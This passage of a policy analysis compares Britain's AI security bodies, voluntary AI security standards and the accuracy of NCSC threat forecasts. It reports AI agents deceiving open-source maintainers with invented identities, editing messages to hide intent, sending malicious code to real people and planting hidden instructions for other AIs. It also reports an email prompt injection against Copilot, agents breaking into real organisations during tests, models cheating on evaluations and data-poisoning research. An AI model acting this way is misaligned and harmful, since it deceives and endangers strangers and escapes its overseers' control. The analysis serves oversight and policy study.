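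In the worst case, an agent researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them to run malicious code, and it attempted prompt injection by leaving hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up.

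AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, but a less careful person might have run it on an ordinary laptop.

The agents did all this in pursuit of the task. In some runs, AISI's instructions mistakenly implied that no solution existed within the rules, which may have pushed the agents towards forbidden methods. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI couldn't say how far their behaviour reflected a belief that the people they were messaging were part of the test.

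AISI responded well to the alarm but had prepared badly for the tests. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran, so the behaviour, which started on 25 July, went undetected for up to three days until it set off a general security alarm. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. A week before the alert, it had also published research finding that models cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations, so it should have expected trouble from an agent with a hard task and an open internet connection. The maintainers the agents tried to fool had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and a body that only writes guidance doesn't impose that kind of risk on strangers.

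The disclosure is still useful evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted to similar incidents just days before, and some commentators wondered whether those were stunts to show off powerful products, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI had less reason to stage an incident, because it doesn't sell a model and the story made it look careless. As an institute that studies dangerous AI, it does gain some importance when AI looks dangerous, but it could have shown the danger without embarrassing itself.

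AISI briefed the NCSC on the day it discovered the incident, and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around 1 October, about two months after the alert. By then it had made the three changes it had promised, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, they monitor tests while they run, and they have reviewed how they design the tests. The NCSC supported the work. The changes are close to the NCSC's general advice on risky agents from that August, and AISI would have avoided most of the trouble if it had taken the advised steps in July.

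The problem persists in newer models. AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This time, the software projects were simulated.

### How the three bodies compare

The three bodies differ in technical reach, meaning how much of an AI system each can inspect or test. AISI can examine the models most closely. The NCSC knows far more about attackers, and LASR has a small research budget.

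| | AISI | NCSC | LASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | "Substantial", according to its home page, which gives no annual sum | No separate current annual figure; £60 million announced for Cyber Shield in 2026 | £8.22 million at launch in 2024; no annual figure |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | No public figure for its AI specialists | A first group of ten doctoral students at Oxford; no public total |
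| Computing power | Also "substantial"; amount not given | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Unreleased models | Yes, by voluntary agreement | No published arrangement of its own | No published arrangement, and no frontier developer on its partner lists |
| Classified intelligence | Works with the national security agencies; extent unpublished | Yes | Intelligence agencies are partners; researchers' access unpublished |
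| Legal power to inspect models | None | None | None |
| Subjects | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, safeguards, effects on people | Security of AI, AI for security, AI-enabled threats | Mostly security of AI |

Funding can't be compared properly because none of the public figures is an annual budget, but the staff figures are a bit more helpful. AISI had about two dozen researchers in early 2024, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, so its technical staff have grown at least fourfold. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it recruits top specialists even though private companies pay better.

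Only AISI is known to run unreleased models with their filters off. The NCSC's advantage is that it can combine classified intelligence with information from companies, academics and public sources, as it does in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. AISI can show that a model can take over a network for $168, but it can't tell from the test whether any criminal gang is doing so. The NCSC might see such attacks, and it can warn the victims, such as a hospital.

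LASR's unique role is harder to identify. It trains doctoral students and helps small firms, and it could fund slow mathematical work that doesn't suit a testing institute working to launch dates. But AISI also pays for outside research. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister's answer that the Alignment Project, an AISI-led group that funds research on making AI systems follow people's goals, was distributing up to £27 million. That is more than three times LASR's launch grant, although it includes partners' money and neither sum is annual.

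AISI also does research in LASR's field. In October 2025 it published work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. The Turing is also a LASR partner, but this project included an AI company, which makes it much easier to study how large models respond to poisoned data.

### Where they cooperate

In January 2025, in answer to a peer's question about LASR, Lord Vallance said that AISI was working with LASR and the NCSC to understand how cyber security and AI security affect each other, and that the three coordinated where they shared objectives. He did not name a project.

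AISI's cooperation with the NCSC has since become quite concrete. In September 2025 Kate of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of AISI wrote a joint post about ways to bypass the safeguards of AI models. Software companies have long paid outsiders to report flaws privately so the companies can fix them, and OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to do the same for safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies thought these programmes could help. The NCSC contributed its knowledge of handling reports of software flaws, and AISI contributed its experience of breaking safeguards.

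In 2026 the two bodies published joint advice on using AI for defence and ran a pilot that helped government departments search their own code. The pilot partly made up for a limit of AISI's tests. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre explained that simulated environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in the real world.

The link with LASR is less visible. The AI Security Institute names LASR as a partner in its research agenda, but none of the summaries on its list of publications up to October 2026 mentions LASR, while two mention the NCSC. The institute and LASR may cooperate on work they don't publish, or the partnership may consist mainly of meetings.

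### Depending on companies' goodwill

The AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on developers' promises for access to their models. According to AISI's 2024 account, 11 countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to work together on safety tests. No British law requires them to keep to that agreement, and critics can fairly question the value of a tester if the companies it tests can refuse access.

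In September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days. In its 2024 plan, its quickest kind of test took up to two weeks, so a 17-day gap could use up all the time available for testing before release.

However, a legal power might not have helped, because the developers are American and their own government asked them to wait. If a British law had required them to hand over the models, they would have had to defy one of the two governments, and they would probably have defied Britain or launched their products there later. To measure what a model can do, AISI also needs the developer to switch off the model's filters and answer questions when something breaks, and companies do this better when they want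 to.

AI companies have reasons to cooperate with AISI. Its skilled attackers look for weaknesses in their models before criminals do, and the companies can point to their work with the government when politicians ask about safety. AISI doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download, and it has published results on several Chinese ones.

A tester that needs companies' permission might go easy on them. The evidence from 2026 is mildly reassuring. AISI published an account of Mythos 5 trying to deceive real people, then reported that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. Two months later, it reported on new tests of OpenAI's models with the safeguards off, which OpenAI could have refused. However, every model in the Zero Energy results came from OpenAI. AISI says it expects to test other companies' models in future, but has not said when.

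AISI isn't asking for more power. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute doesn't want to impose requirements on developers and would rather work with them on good practice that might later become formal standards. Ministers have said they will legislate where the evidence shows serious gaps. The 17 days look like evidence of a gap, but Parliament can't easily close it. A law would be more effective with a developer that wants to sell in Britain but has never agreed to any tests, because no foreign government would be telling it to refuse and AISI's present arrangements give it no reason to accept.

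## Does voluntary advice change what AI developers do?

Neither AISI nor the NCSC can make a developer fix a flaw, so both depend on companies choosing to act. Ministers and the NCSC have long held that good advice can spread without a law. In their view, experts write clear guidance, a standards body turns it into a formal standard, buyers ask for products that meet it, and suppliers who ignore it lose contracts and reputation. Critics reply that a company racing to release its next product will skip whatever the law doesn't require, particularly if its customers would suffer most of the damage. The little evidence available favours the critics.

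### From guidelines to a European standard

The 2023 guidelines describe good practice from design to operation, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a given company follows them. To make the advice more precise, DSIT asked for views between 15 May and 9 August 2024, and on 31 January 2025 it published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which it had developed with the NCSC.

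The code has 13 principles grouped into five phases, and each principle has numbered provisions. The new phase is "secure end of life". If the broadband company retires its helpdesk assistant, it has to delete the data and configuration securely, because someone who obtained the old model might still extract customers' names and addresses from it.

The code is also clearer about each party's role. Developers create or adapt AI, system operators deploy it in an organisation, and data custodians control the data it uses. One company can have several roles. The broadband company is an operator because it runs the assistant, a developer because it trained the rented model further, and a data custodian because it controls the archive of emails. End-users, such as its customers, mostly receive protection. The code probably doesn't cover firms that only sell other people's models or academics who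 build systems purely for research.

DSIT used "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for something that is possible. Since the whole code is voluntary, "shall" means only that a company can't honestly claim to follow the code without doing the thing. It is still worth looking at which measures got which word:

| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Give the AI only the access to other systems that it needs | |
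| Testing | Test the security of every product before release | Use independent testers |
| Logs | Record what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for signs of trouble |
| Updates | Provide security updates where possible | Test a major update as if it were a new model |
| Suppliers | Investigate an outside provider before using it | Make sure the provider follows the code |

The strongest wording applies to limiting permissions, the measure that helps most against prompt injection. But a company could test its own products, never read its logs, and still meet every requirement in the table.

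Some provisions deal with problems that developers can't fully solve. The 2023 guidelines already advised developers to warn the operator about such threats, and the code adds that the operator has to warn end-users. The broadband company's customers would learn that a hostile email might mislead the assistant, though it isn't obvious what they could do about it. The rule on poisoned data is more useful because it requires developers to document where their public training data came from. DSIT recommends recording each page's address and the date it was collected. If somebody later reports that a website carried poisoned text in a particular week, the developer can check whether it used that text in training.

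DSIT then took the code to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI's first version kept the 13 principles and expanded them into 72 items that a company can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. On 8 December 2025 ETSI adopted a full European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, national standards organisations had voted for it and had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards.

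The requirements changed little along the way. Buyers mainly gain a companion document that auditors can use to assess whether a system conforms. ETSI's drafting rules ban "must" except in quotations, so "shall" is the strongest wording its standards can use. Even a full European Standard is not binding until a law or a contract refers to it.

### Why a standard might spread, and why it might not

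Voluntary standards have some advantages over legislation. AI changes quickly, and a standards committee can revise its text faster than Parliament can amend an Act. A legal duty to prevent prompt injection would be useless while nobody knows how to prevent it. Buyers can also enforce a standard without a new law.

Suppose an independent security test costs a developer £200,000 and would prevent a breach that otherwise has a 5% chance of happening. The breach would cost the developer £1 million in lost business and its customers £10 million. The developer's own expected loss is 5% of £1 million, or £50,000, so a purely selfish developer will skip the test, however good the guidance is. Including the customers' losses raises the expected loss to £550,000, which is well above the price of the test. If a hospital group with a £5 million contract to award insists on the test, the developer will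 probably pay for it.

Voluntary security advice works only if buyers ask developers to follow it. A small company that rents a frontier model can't negotiate with the developer and usually can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so it has little reason to pay more for security. Reputational pressure has the same weakness, because it applies only to failures that customers hear about. ETSI's success with mobile phones is a weak precedent, because a phone must follow the network's standards to make calls, whereas an insecure chatbot works normally until someone attacks it.

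Britain has tried voluntary advice before, with smart devices such as internet-connected cameras and baby monitors. The government published a code for their makers in October 2018, and ETSI turned it into a European Standard in 2020. Ministers then decided that manufacturers were changing too slowly. Since April 2024 the law has banned easily guessable default passwords and required manufacturers to say how to report flaws and how long they will provide security updates. The voluntary code gave Parliament a tested text to copy from, but it took five and a half years to get from that code to a small set of legal duties. At the same pace, the AI code would become law in the middle of 2030.

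Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security, is a more hopeful precedent. The government requires it of suppliers for some public contracts, and DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reported in September that the scheme was still growing. But after more than a decade, the scheme issues only tens of thousands of certificates a year, while the UK has over five million businesses, though most have no employees.

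The government doesn't appear to have made the AI code a general condition of public contracts, which would be the obvious way to test its theory. In the code itself, checking that a supplier complies is only a recommendation (a "should").

### The evidence on uptake

There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how many companies follow the code or the ETSI standard. The code has no provision for companies to register or report their compliance, so there is no list of adopters to count.

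The available figures measure approval. DSIT reported that 80% of those who answered its call for views endorsed the plan, and that support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. People who answer a government consultation are not a random sample, and they can endorse a voluntary code without committing to follow it. DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) mentions surveys of AI cyber security that DSIT had already published. These may be useful as a baseline, but they can't show what the code changed because they came before it.

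The government has also been slow. It promised to update the code to match the ETSI standard, but in May 2026, five months after ETSI adopted the final version, the code's official page still showed no changes since its publication.

Other evidence suggests that advice often fails to change behaviour. The NCSC admits that many organisations don't follow its main framework for essential services, and Gekker and colleagues found a similar gap between advice and practice in AI security. AISI's staff know the subject as well as anyone in Britain, yet in July 2026 they gave hacking agents unmonitored access to the internet. A start-up with five engineers would probably make similar mistakes.

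Insecure products also kept reaching the market. In January 2025 researchers at the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database containing users' chat histories and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. This was an ordinary mistake that any security guidance of the past twenty years would have warned against. DeepSeek did not help write the British guidelines, so the case is weak evidence about the companies that did.

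Microsoft contributed to the guidelines. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which reads a worker's emails and files to answer questions. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions. When the worker later asked Copilot about something related, the assistant could pick up the email and leak internal data, without the worker clicking on anything. The guidelines tell designers to limit what an assistant can do because of attacks like this. Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it and said that no customers had been harmed. The code requires companies to publish a policy for handling such reports, and in this case the voluntary system worked well.

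OpenAI, another contributor, had a worse case. Carla Baker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks said that an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the incident took months to detect and disclose (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). It was one of several incidents in which frontier models hacked real organisations during testing.

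A company can help write the advice and still release a product with the weakness it describes, as these cases show. The cases don't establish how common such failures are, or whether companies that follow the advice have fewer of them.

The government has had better results where it checks systems itself. According to Muncaster, Narayan said in October that a central service that monitors government systems for vulnerabilities had helped to cut the time taken to fix them from 50 days to eight. The service tells a department about a specific vulnerability in one of its systems, which is much harder to ignore than a document about good practice. Departments may have improved for other reasons too, but a general code has no comparable result.

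### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers never intended to rely on the code alone. When they launched it, a statement to UK Parliament described separate, "highly targeted" legislation for the most powerful AI systems, which would build on promises frontier companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. That legislation hasn't followed, and the government has instead been adding AI to a bill on another subject.

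The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates regulations that cover services such as energy, health and drinking water. Companies that manage IT for other organisations would have to promptly report significant or potentially significant incidents. Regulators could also designate firms, such as one that runs diagnostic tests for the NHS, as "critical suppliers" that would have to meet minimum security requirements. Penalties for serious breaches would be linked to turnover, according to Cyber Exchange's *Government introduces the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

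The Bill didn't finish its passage before the parliamentary session ended in April 2026, and the government carried it over to the next one (Osborne Clarke, *Cyber security*, 2026). By then, critics had begun to ask whether it covered AI properly. In January, PauseAI UK (2026), a group that wants to pause frontier AI development, submitted evidence about the risks of autonomous systems. In March, an MP asked whether the Bill's reporting rules would cover new kinds of failure by such systems in critical infrastructure (Parallel Parliament).

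Pressure grew in September. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government had broadened the test for reporting incidents and was exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. Peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Kelly (2026) covered their proposal in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, under a headline that also called for less reliance on foreign technology. A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to spot the risks.

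The committee was mainly worried about discrimination and privacy, but its complaint also applies to security. Under the code, a developer that can't remove a weakness meets its duty by telling the operator about it. That is fair when nobody can fix the weakness, but it also lets a developer disclose a weakness that is merely difficult to fix, leaving the operator with the £10 million loss.

### The October measures

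On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced several measures:

- The government would consider how the Bill could help to identify and report near misses, make sure that investigators properly understand AI incidents, and reduce AI-driven risks that spread across organisations.
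- The NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would plan the response to AI agents that cause serious harm.
- The government would extend its search for flaws in its own code, after pilots that found and addressed 1,352 of them.
- It would explore how British expertise in hardware could help to verify companies' claims about their AI systems.

Most of these were promises to consider something. The Cabinet Office said the matter was urgent because a major incident with AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally plan for. Its measures would also cover loss of control, which the 2023 guidelines left out.

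The idea of reporting near misses comes from fields such as aviation, where pilots report close calls as well as crashes so that others can learn from them. AISI's escaped agents did no known harm, so an ordinary reporting rule, which applies only when there is damage, might not have covered them.

Baker made two good objections in Muncaster's report. A reporting duty depends on how well it defines "frontier" and "incident", and nobody can report an incident they haven't noticed. She wants companies to monitor agents while they run. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and would benefit, but the Medicare case supports her. If the government wants quick reports, it will probably have to legally require companies to read the logs.

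Penalties can also discourage reporting. Pilots report close calls partly because the system protects people who admit honest mistakes. A developer that faces a fine linked to its turnover has a reason to classify its near misses as something else. Regulators could avoid this by punishing companies for hiding near misses, not for having them.

A week after Narayan's statement, the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how such incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) warns in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer,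 require tests and impose sanctions. She also objected that Parliament would have about one day, 26 October, to examine the clause.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a government can't investigate an incident inside a model without some power to inspect it. Smith is right that a power of this size deserves more than a day. She also cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. If heavier EU rules explain the whole gap, which is doubtful, they affect about one release in 25. That is a real drawback, but some people would accept it in return for being able to inspect the models that run a power grid.

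The clause would reach only developers whose models matter to essential services. A company that sells shops a chatbot that leaks data would still have only the code to follow. The law would also take effect slowly, because the Bill's measures come into force in phases after Royal Assent and many need secondary legislation, as ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* explains.

The EU has moved faster than the UK. Its Cyber Resilience Act now requires manufacturers of digital products to report vulnerabilities and security incidents by tight deadlines (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). British companies that sell such products in the EU have to comply whatever the UK Parliament decides.

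### What data would settle the question

A repeated survey would be the cheapest way to start measuring whether the code changes what firms do. The government already runs an annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey, which could track whether firms that use AI meet particular provisions of the code. Firms may not know the code's name, so it would be better to ask what they do, such as whether anybody reads their AI assistant's logs.

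The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of 500 firms say yes one year and 36% of another 500 say yes the next. The margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points either way, so the whole rise could just about be due to chance. With 2,000 firms a year the margin falls to about three points. Even a real rise might have happened without the code, so the survey should also cover similar firms in a country that never promoted it.

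Surveys also rely on companies being honest. Some of the code's requirements can be checked from outside, such as publishing a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. A researcher could check a hundred AI companies' websites in a week or two and use archived copies to see which policies appeared after January 2025. To check the other requirements, independent testers could buy a random sample of products, attack them, and score the results using ETSI's assessment document.

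The best experiment would be for the government to require the ETSI standard in half of its new AI contracts, chosen at random, and have the same testers attack the products from both groups. If the products held to the standard were clearly harder to break, ministers would have proof that standards work when buyers require them. If they weren't, the standard or the auditing would be at fault, and making the same text law wouldn't help much.

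There are too few frontier developers for a survey, so somebody has to examine each one. Reports of near misses would help, provided that the government also knows how many hours each company's agents run. Ten reports from a company over a million hours would be a better record than two from another over a thousand.

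## How good have the NCSC's warnings about AI attacks been?

The NCSC asks organisations to spend money now because of what it expects attackers to do with AI over the next few years. It calls its assessment team the authoritative voice on the cyber threat to Britain, because the team can combine secret intelligence with public information. The team's first forecast about AI dates from January 2024, so some of its predictions can now be checked against events.

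### How the NCSC makes a forecast

The NCSC Assessment team also consults experts in government, companies and allied countries. It publishes its judgements without the evidence for each, so readers can't tell whether a judgement is based on an intercepted message or a newspaper article.

Its probability words have fixed meanings. British intelligence analysts share a yardstick, set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, that gives each phrase a range:

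| Phrase | Approximate chance |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

"Realistic possibility" sounds like a minor worry but means nearly an even chance. People hear "unlikely" as "no", even though it can mean a 30% chance.

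A single forecast is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the NCSC calls ten unrelated events "highly likely", eight or nine of them should happen. Statisticians often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance scores 0.09 if it doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

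### What the NCSC predicted

In January 2024 the NCSC looked two years ahead. Its main judgements were:

- AI would **almost certainly** increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks.
- AI would **almost certainly** make it easier to research targets and to trick people.
- More sophisticated uses were **highly likely** to be restricted to groups with good training data, expertise and money, and **unlikely** to arrive before 2025.
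- It was **almost certain** that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to others.
- Criminals' use of AI would **likely** add to the threat from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The analysts also graded how much AI would help different attackers with each stage of a break-in. They expected AI to give even the best state hackers only "minimal uplift" in lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others on the same network. All of this assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI.

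McFadden presented the second assessment in May 2025, telling the NCSC's annual conference that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", as Tech Monitor reported. In NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the analysts judged that:

- The most significant development would **highly likely** be AI that helps people find flaws in software and write code to exploit them.
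- Attackers already needed only days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, and AI would **almost certainly** shorten that time.
- Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were **unlikely** to 2027.
- There was a **realistic possibility** that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lagged.
- There was only a **remote chance** that everyone would have AI defences by 2027, so a divide between protected and exposed systems was **almost certain**.

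They added that technical surprise was "likely", a sensible caveat that also gives them some cover.

The NCSC's latest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in autumn 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. In its annual review of 3 November, which covers the same period, the NCSC judged it **highly likely** that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. It also thought it **highly likely** that China, Russia and other states would by then routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals. A few months earlier, the NCSC had called it **likely** that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI.

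### The score so far

The NCSC's most prominent forecast, that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, can't be checked. The number of "nationally significant" incidents it handled rose from 89 to 204 in the year to September 2025, according to The European's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns*. RUSI noted that "highly significant" incidents, a more serious category, rose by 50%. But CPO Magazine reports that three software vulnerabilities accounted for 29 of the incidents, and nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks would have happened without AI. ISMS.online's *Where AI Threats Are Heading and What to Do About Them* claims that many of the 2024 predictions came true, but the company sells security compliance software.

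Other judgements, such as those on phishing, are easier to check. Fred Heiding and colleagues ran an experiment with 101 people in 2024. About 54% clicked the link in emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The law firm Alston & Bird, summarising one of the NCSC's annual reviews, says that attackers had run fully automated spear-phishing campaigns.

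Anthropic supplied the best public evidence on attackers. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used its Claude models to write ransomware, which he sold for $400 to $1,200. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in September to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and used them to move between systems.

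By 2026, AI was finding very large numbers of security flaws. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from NCSC New Zealand (a separate body from the UK's NCSC), reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. In late October, governments and companies rushed to install updates after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites depend on, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

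In the table below, "right" means that the outcome the NCSC thought more likely happened, and "too early" means that the forecast period hasn't ended or the evidence isn't available yet.

| Forecast | Judgement | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI makes tricking people easier (almost certain) | Right | AI-written phishing matched human experts in 2024 |
| January 2024 | Capable groups sell AI-enabled tools (almost certain) | Right | A criminal sold ransomware written with Claude |
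| January 2024 | Advanced uses before 2025 (unlikely) | Right | No public case before 2025 |
| January 2024 | Minimal help for state hackers in lateral movement (no probability word) | Wrong | A Chinese group used Claude for it in September 2025 |
| May 2025 | Finding and exploiting flaws is the biggest development (highly likely) | Right | Thousands of flaws found in 2026, though mostly by defenders |
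| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks to 2027 (unlikely) | Too early | Done in simulations; no confirmed criminal or state attack |
| May 2025 | Less time between disclosure and attack (almost certain) | Too early | Industry claims, but no good figures |
| June 2026 | Known flaws in old technology exploited at scale by 2028 (likely) | Too early | No measured rise by November 2026 |
| November 2026 | AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 (highly likely) | Too early | Two years left |
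| November 2026 | States routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 (highly likely) | Too early | States already use it; "routinely" is undefined |

The NCSC got four forecasts right and one wrong, but three of the correct ones were easy. Cameron had said in June 2023 that language models helped with phishing, and by that July criminals were advertising a hacking chatbot called WormGPT. The forecast that nothing advanced would happen before 2025 covered only 11 months. Anyone who assumed that the trends of 2023 would continue would have got all three right.

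The forecast about finding flaws is better. The NCSC picked this out as the most important development about a year before Mythos Preview made it obvious. The idea was not new, as Google had reported in November 2024 that its AI agent had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

The wrong forecast rested on the analysts' view in 2024 that attackers would be held back mainly by a shortage of good data to train their own AI. The Chinese group didn't need to train anything, because it could rent a general-purpose model and trick it into helping. The NCSC partly corrected this in 2025, when it said most groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models, but it still thought only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term.

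### Fully automated attacks

The 2025 forecast on automation mattered most to defenders, because a fully automated attacker can work on thousands of targets at once. The NCSC wrote that fully automated attacks were unlikely to be developed in the period to 2027 and that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop".

Four months later, the Chinese group came fairly close to full automation. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work, which was one reason the group still needed people.

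By the end of 2026, AI could take over a network in a test without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network. Some AI agents had also broken into real organisations during tests that went wrong, though nobody had told them to attack those organisations. But in July 2026 the NCSC had still not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real system, and no public report since then clearly describes one by a criminal group or a state.

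Whether the NCSC was wrong depends on what it meant by "development" and "to 2027". If "development" meant that somebody would build an AI system able to carry out such an attack, the NCSC was wrong by December 2026 at the latest, allowing for the flaws in AISI's test. If it meant that attackers would use one, the forecast still stands. "To 2027" could mean until the first day of the year or the last. If it meant the first day, the forecast has less than a month to run and will probably hold. If it meant the last, the forecast has more than a year to run, and a 25–35% chance now looks much too low, because criminals may be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by next summer.

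The NCSC's use of "unlikely" was defensible in May 2025, when models had only just begun to solve AISI's expert-level puzzles and none had completed a cyber range. But its statement that skilled people "will need" to stay involved was more certain than the odds justified. It included no probability word, and a security manager could reasonably have read it as a promise.

### A rise that nobody had measured

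The NCSC's tone changed sharply in 2026. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, told Sky News that such models were "warning shots" and that organisations needed to act with "10 times urgency". He also said he did not currently consider AI a national security threat (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*).

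On 22 June the Five Eyes agencies issued a joint alert saying they expected advanced AI to increase cyber risk over the coming months. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Alexander Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the alert a rare statement and says it treated cyber risk as a matter for an organisation's leaders as well as its technicians.

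More than four months later, Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, again in the coming months. Officials pointed to the number of flaws that software makers were fixing. The volunteers and companies who maintain Linux, the operating system on most internet servers, had patched more than a thousand in one month. But Alexander Martin also reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

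That admission is hard to reconcile with Horne's speech in April, when he said that frontier AI was "rapidly enabling discovery and exploitation of existing vulnerabilities at scale" (quoted in ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*). AI was enabling discovery, but there was little public evidence that it was enabling exploitation.

The gap has several possible explanations. Defenders got the best models first, and the developers' safeguards stop some criminals. Many attackers may not need new flaws, because the old methods still work. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Victims can also take months to notice a break-in, so a rise that began in September might not show up until 2027.

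The NCSC's incident figures don't help much because they are inconsistent. Horne said in April that the centre was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* quotes him as calling the number "fairly steady" since the previous review. But the new review counts only 80 such incidents in the year from 1 September 2025. At four a week, there would already have been about 130 between September and the April speech.

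So either the NCSC changed how it counts or Horne's April figure was out of date. The share of incidents that the NCSC rated nationally significant also fell to 24% (80 out of 337). It had been nearly half the year before, according to Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025). If the NCSC recalculated the earlier years using its current method, outsiders could see whether serious attacks had risen or fallen since the first frontier hacking models appeared.

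The last warning of the year came on 1 December, when Peter Haigh responded to AISI's results with his blog post about a "major step change" in AI's offensive capability. Four weeks earlier, according to ABC News's summary, the annual review had said that attackers were more likely to use AI to scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. The two statements can both be true, because the post was about what models can do and the review was about what attackers choose to do with them. But an organisation that read only the review would have been less alarmed.

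### What the secret sources added

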